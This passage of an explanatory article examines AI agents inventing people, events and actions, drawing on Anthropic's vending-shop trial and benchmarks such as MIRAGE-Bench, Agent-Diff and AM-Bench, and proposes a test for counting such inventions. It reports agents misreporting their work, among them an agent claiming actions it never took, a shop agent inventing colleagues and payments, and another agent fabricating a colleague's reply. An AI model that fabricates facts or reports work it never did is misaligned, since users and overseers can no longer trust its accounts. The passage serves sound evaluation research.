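The companies also gave the agent two software colleagues, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius. When a customer requested a new product, the agent now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. Prices and waiting times increased, but the agent's promises became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the changes that helped most.

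The business improved a great deal, growing to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The AI chief executive seems to have contributed little. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same model as the shop agent and shared many of its blind spots. A second copy of a model may therefore be just as bad at judging whether a colleague exists.

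Did the agent go on inventing people and events? Anthropic's account describes no new Sarah and no second blazer, but it doesn't say that such inventions stopped, and it gives no count for either phase. It does describe a few related incidents:

- After a report of shoplifting, the agent asked what had been stolen so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. At least in Anthropic's telling, it didn't make up names for them.
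- During a vote on a name for the chief executive, the agent announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the actual job. A colleague had persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for Mihir's suggested name.
- In a long overnight exchange with the shop agent, Seymour Cash celebrated an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Anthropic doesn't say what, if anything, lay behind this.

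A clearer case comes from the newsroom trial at The Wall Street Journal, where the agent claimed to have left cash beside the machine. It invented this after the first shop trial, but not necessarily under the improved set-up, because reporters tried the set-ups from both phases.

Even a reliable drop in inventions would not show which change caused it. The model, instructions, tools, procedures and colleagues all changed, and Anthropic kept adjusting them, so the two phases have no clear boundary. The customers' behavior changed too, because employees grew tired of pressing the agent for deals. To measure the effect of the order-tracking system, for example, Anthropic would have to run the same model with and without it, keeping the instructions and customers the same.

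### How often agents invent things in tests

Benchmarks provide the repeated tests that the shop did not. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected moments when agents tend to go wrong, saved everything the agent could read at that point, and asked different models for the next step. Another model, o4-mini, scored each response as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The table gives the share of hallucinated responses for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran the first shop, and the range across the 11 models with complete results.

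| What the agent faces | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A question it lacks the information to answer | 37.1% | 32.3–49.6% |
| An action that did not have the expected effect | 20.5% | 20.5–56.4% |
| A goal that it cannot reach | 45.7% | 41.2–65.0% |
| Vague or misleading instructions | 20.3% | 20.3–49.3% |
| A history of repeated actions | 32.5% | 22.7–59.1% |
| A history containing errors | 18.5% | 18.5–40.4% |
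| Distracting pop-ups | 15.0% | 0.0–15.0% |
| All situations | 29.0% | 29.0–44.2% |

The shop's model had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the 11, so it was not an unusually bad choice for its time. But the researchers selected these moments because they provoke errors, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary work. The scoring is also imperfect, because the scorer, o4-mini, agreed with human judges on about three-quarters of a sample.

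One of the situations resembles the shop's missing contact. An agent asks a simulated colleague for a list of people at a company meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it, which the agent doesn't know. DeepSeek's chat model said it was the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user. In other cases, an agent waiting for someone's answer made up the reply and carried on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on open-ended chat encourages this, but they give no separate rate for it.

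Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use more specific categories. They gave nine models 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other services, and a language model then labelled the errors in about 4,000 runs. Three of its labels match things the shop agent did:

- An invented parameter is a name, time, web address or identification code that the agent presents as real without any basis.
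- An invented action is one that the agent claims to have taken although it doesn't appear in the log.
- Invented context is information that appears nowhere in the instructions, the log or the services' replies.

The published frequencies don't show how often agents invented names, because they group inventions with other errors. Invented parameters and ordinary misuse of parameters together affected 43.3% of runs. Invented actions and context, false claims of success and several other kinds of hallucination together affected 36.8%.

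In one run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a Slack conversation and received its code. Two steps later it wrote a different code and tried to use it, although the correct one was in its context. The shop raised the same puzzle, since Axel's name was presumably in context at some point in the quarrel. Nothing in the shop rejected Sarah, whereas the copy of Slack rejected the false code at once.

When Pysklo and colleagues added the relevant service's documentation to the prompt, the share of runs with hallucinations fell by 21.2 percentage points. Given the overall figure, that implies a drop from about 47% to about 26%. Without the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to have created a shared collection, added eight files and checked the result, when it had done none of these things. With the documentation, it did all three. Supplying the missing information helps, as expected under the fourth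 view, but about a quarter of runs still contained a hallucination. Extra text can also hurt performance. Average scores on one service fell slightly when the prompt included documentation for all four.

### When the agent should have asked

If a required detail is missing and someone could supply it, the agent should usually ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred parts of 48 tasks and ran each version with five models and four scaffolds, 20,160 runs in total. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions. Success fell to 19.4% when they lacked information such as which source to use, and to 12.5% when the goal was missing. It fell to zero when the rules were removed, partly because the scoring enforced rules the agents couldn't see.

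On three of the scaffolds, agents asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete or unclear instructions, compared with 26.6% on the fourth. So the software around the model can matter as much as the model. But Huang and colleagues measured only whether agents asked questions and whether they succeeded, so an agent that didn't ask may have invented the missing detail, searched for it or stopped.

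An agent that guesses can also look competent. *EgoUseBench* (2026) has agents choose items on websites using images from a person's point of view. On 28 tasks where the request was unclear, a model listed as Terra chose the right item 23 times. The researchers reviewed those runs and found that in 20 of them, Terra had chosen while at least two items still fitted the request. The same was true of 18 of Gemini's 21 successes. A test that scored only the final choice would have rewarded all of these guesses as full successes.

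Asking the user does not reliably solve the problem either. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which includes details that only the user knows, the best agent obtained just 44.3% of them by asking. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an agent asked four simulated users which year they meant, and all four named years for which the website had no data. A wrong answer may be worse than no answer, because the missing information then appears to have been supplied.

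### Newer models and the false murder tip

*PersonaCUABench* covers two of the strongest models of autumn 2026. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. Every other model asked in 5% or fewer. The newest models seem more willing to ask, but they still usually went ahead without asking, and the figures don't measure how often they made something up. The trend is also uneven across tests. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used office tasks with missing details, the older GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the later of the two models in the shop's second phase, asked in 23%.

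Instructions may matter more than how new the model is. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked the user a question in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. When the user wanted to review the action, the agents mostly asked for confirmation.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, so the incident doesn't show how the most capable models of the time behaved. Two of the benchmarks also tested Haiku 4.5. When tools failed, it fabricated an answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, although the two models recovered from failures about equally often. On the office tasks, 48.4% of its runs contained a hallucination, compared with 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Haiku 4.5 therefore seems to have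 been fairly prone to invention among the models people were using, but neither benchmark involved writing an example message on a stranger's website.

Newer models make greater use of written reasoning, but the evidence on whether this reduces fabrication is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing, fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points, whereas Yin and colleagues found that training a model to reason made it invent more tools. Reasoning gave agents in the first experiment a chance to notice that data looked incomplete, but the second experiment had no data to inspect. In Kaynar and colleagues' results, the kind of tool failure explained only 6.1% of the variation, and the choice of model only 3.8%.

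### Counting invented people and meetings

None of these rates measures invented people or meetings separately. A test that did would need a complete log of everyone the agent had dealt with, because otherwise a tester couldn't tell an invented colleague from a real one whom nobody had recorded. The shop nearly met this condition, since Andon Labs stood between the agent and its suppliers, but employees could also talk to the agent and to each other.

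The tester would then write several versions of a task. One might omit the supplier's contact, another might omit the place where the parties signed their contract, and a third would omit nothing. The tester would use the complete version to measure how often an agent refuses or asks questions when it has everything it needs, which is the main drawback of most remedies.

For each gap, the tester has to record what the agent did. *AgentHabit* (2026) offers suitable categories. An agent may ask and wait, ask while continuing, state its assumption openly, treat the assumption as fact, or silently leave out the part that depends on it. A report naming Sarah would count as treating an assumption as fact. The tester should also count every kind of invention. Otherwise, a remedy that only replaced false colleagues with false ticket numbers would look like a success.

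Finally, the test needs many runs, because these inventions may be rare. Suppose an agent invents a colleague in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing no invention in 100 runs is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so more than a third of such tests would wrongly suggest that the agent never does it. About 300 runs would bring that chance down to 5%. Comparing two remedies that both work fairly well would take many more.

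A tester could use MIRAGE-Bench's method and freeze the agent's context just before it reports on restocking, which would make hundreds of runs affordable. But the shop agent had been working for weeks before it mentioned Sarah, and the tester couldn't learn from a frozen context what those weeks contributed. The tester would also need some full-length runs, each starting from an empty notebook.
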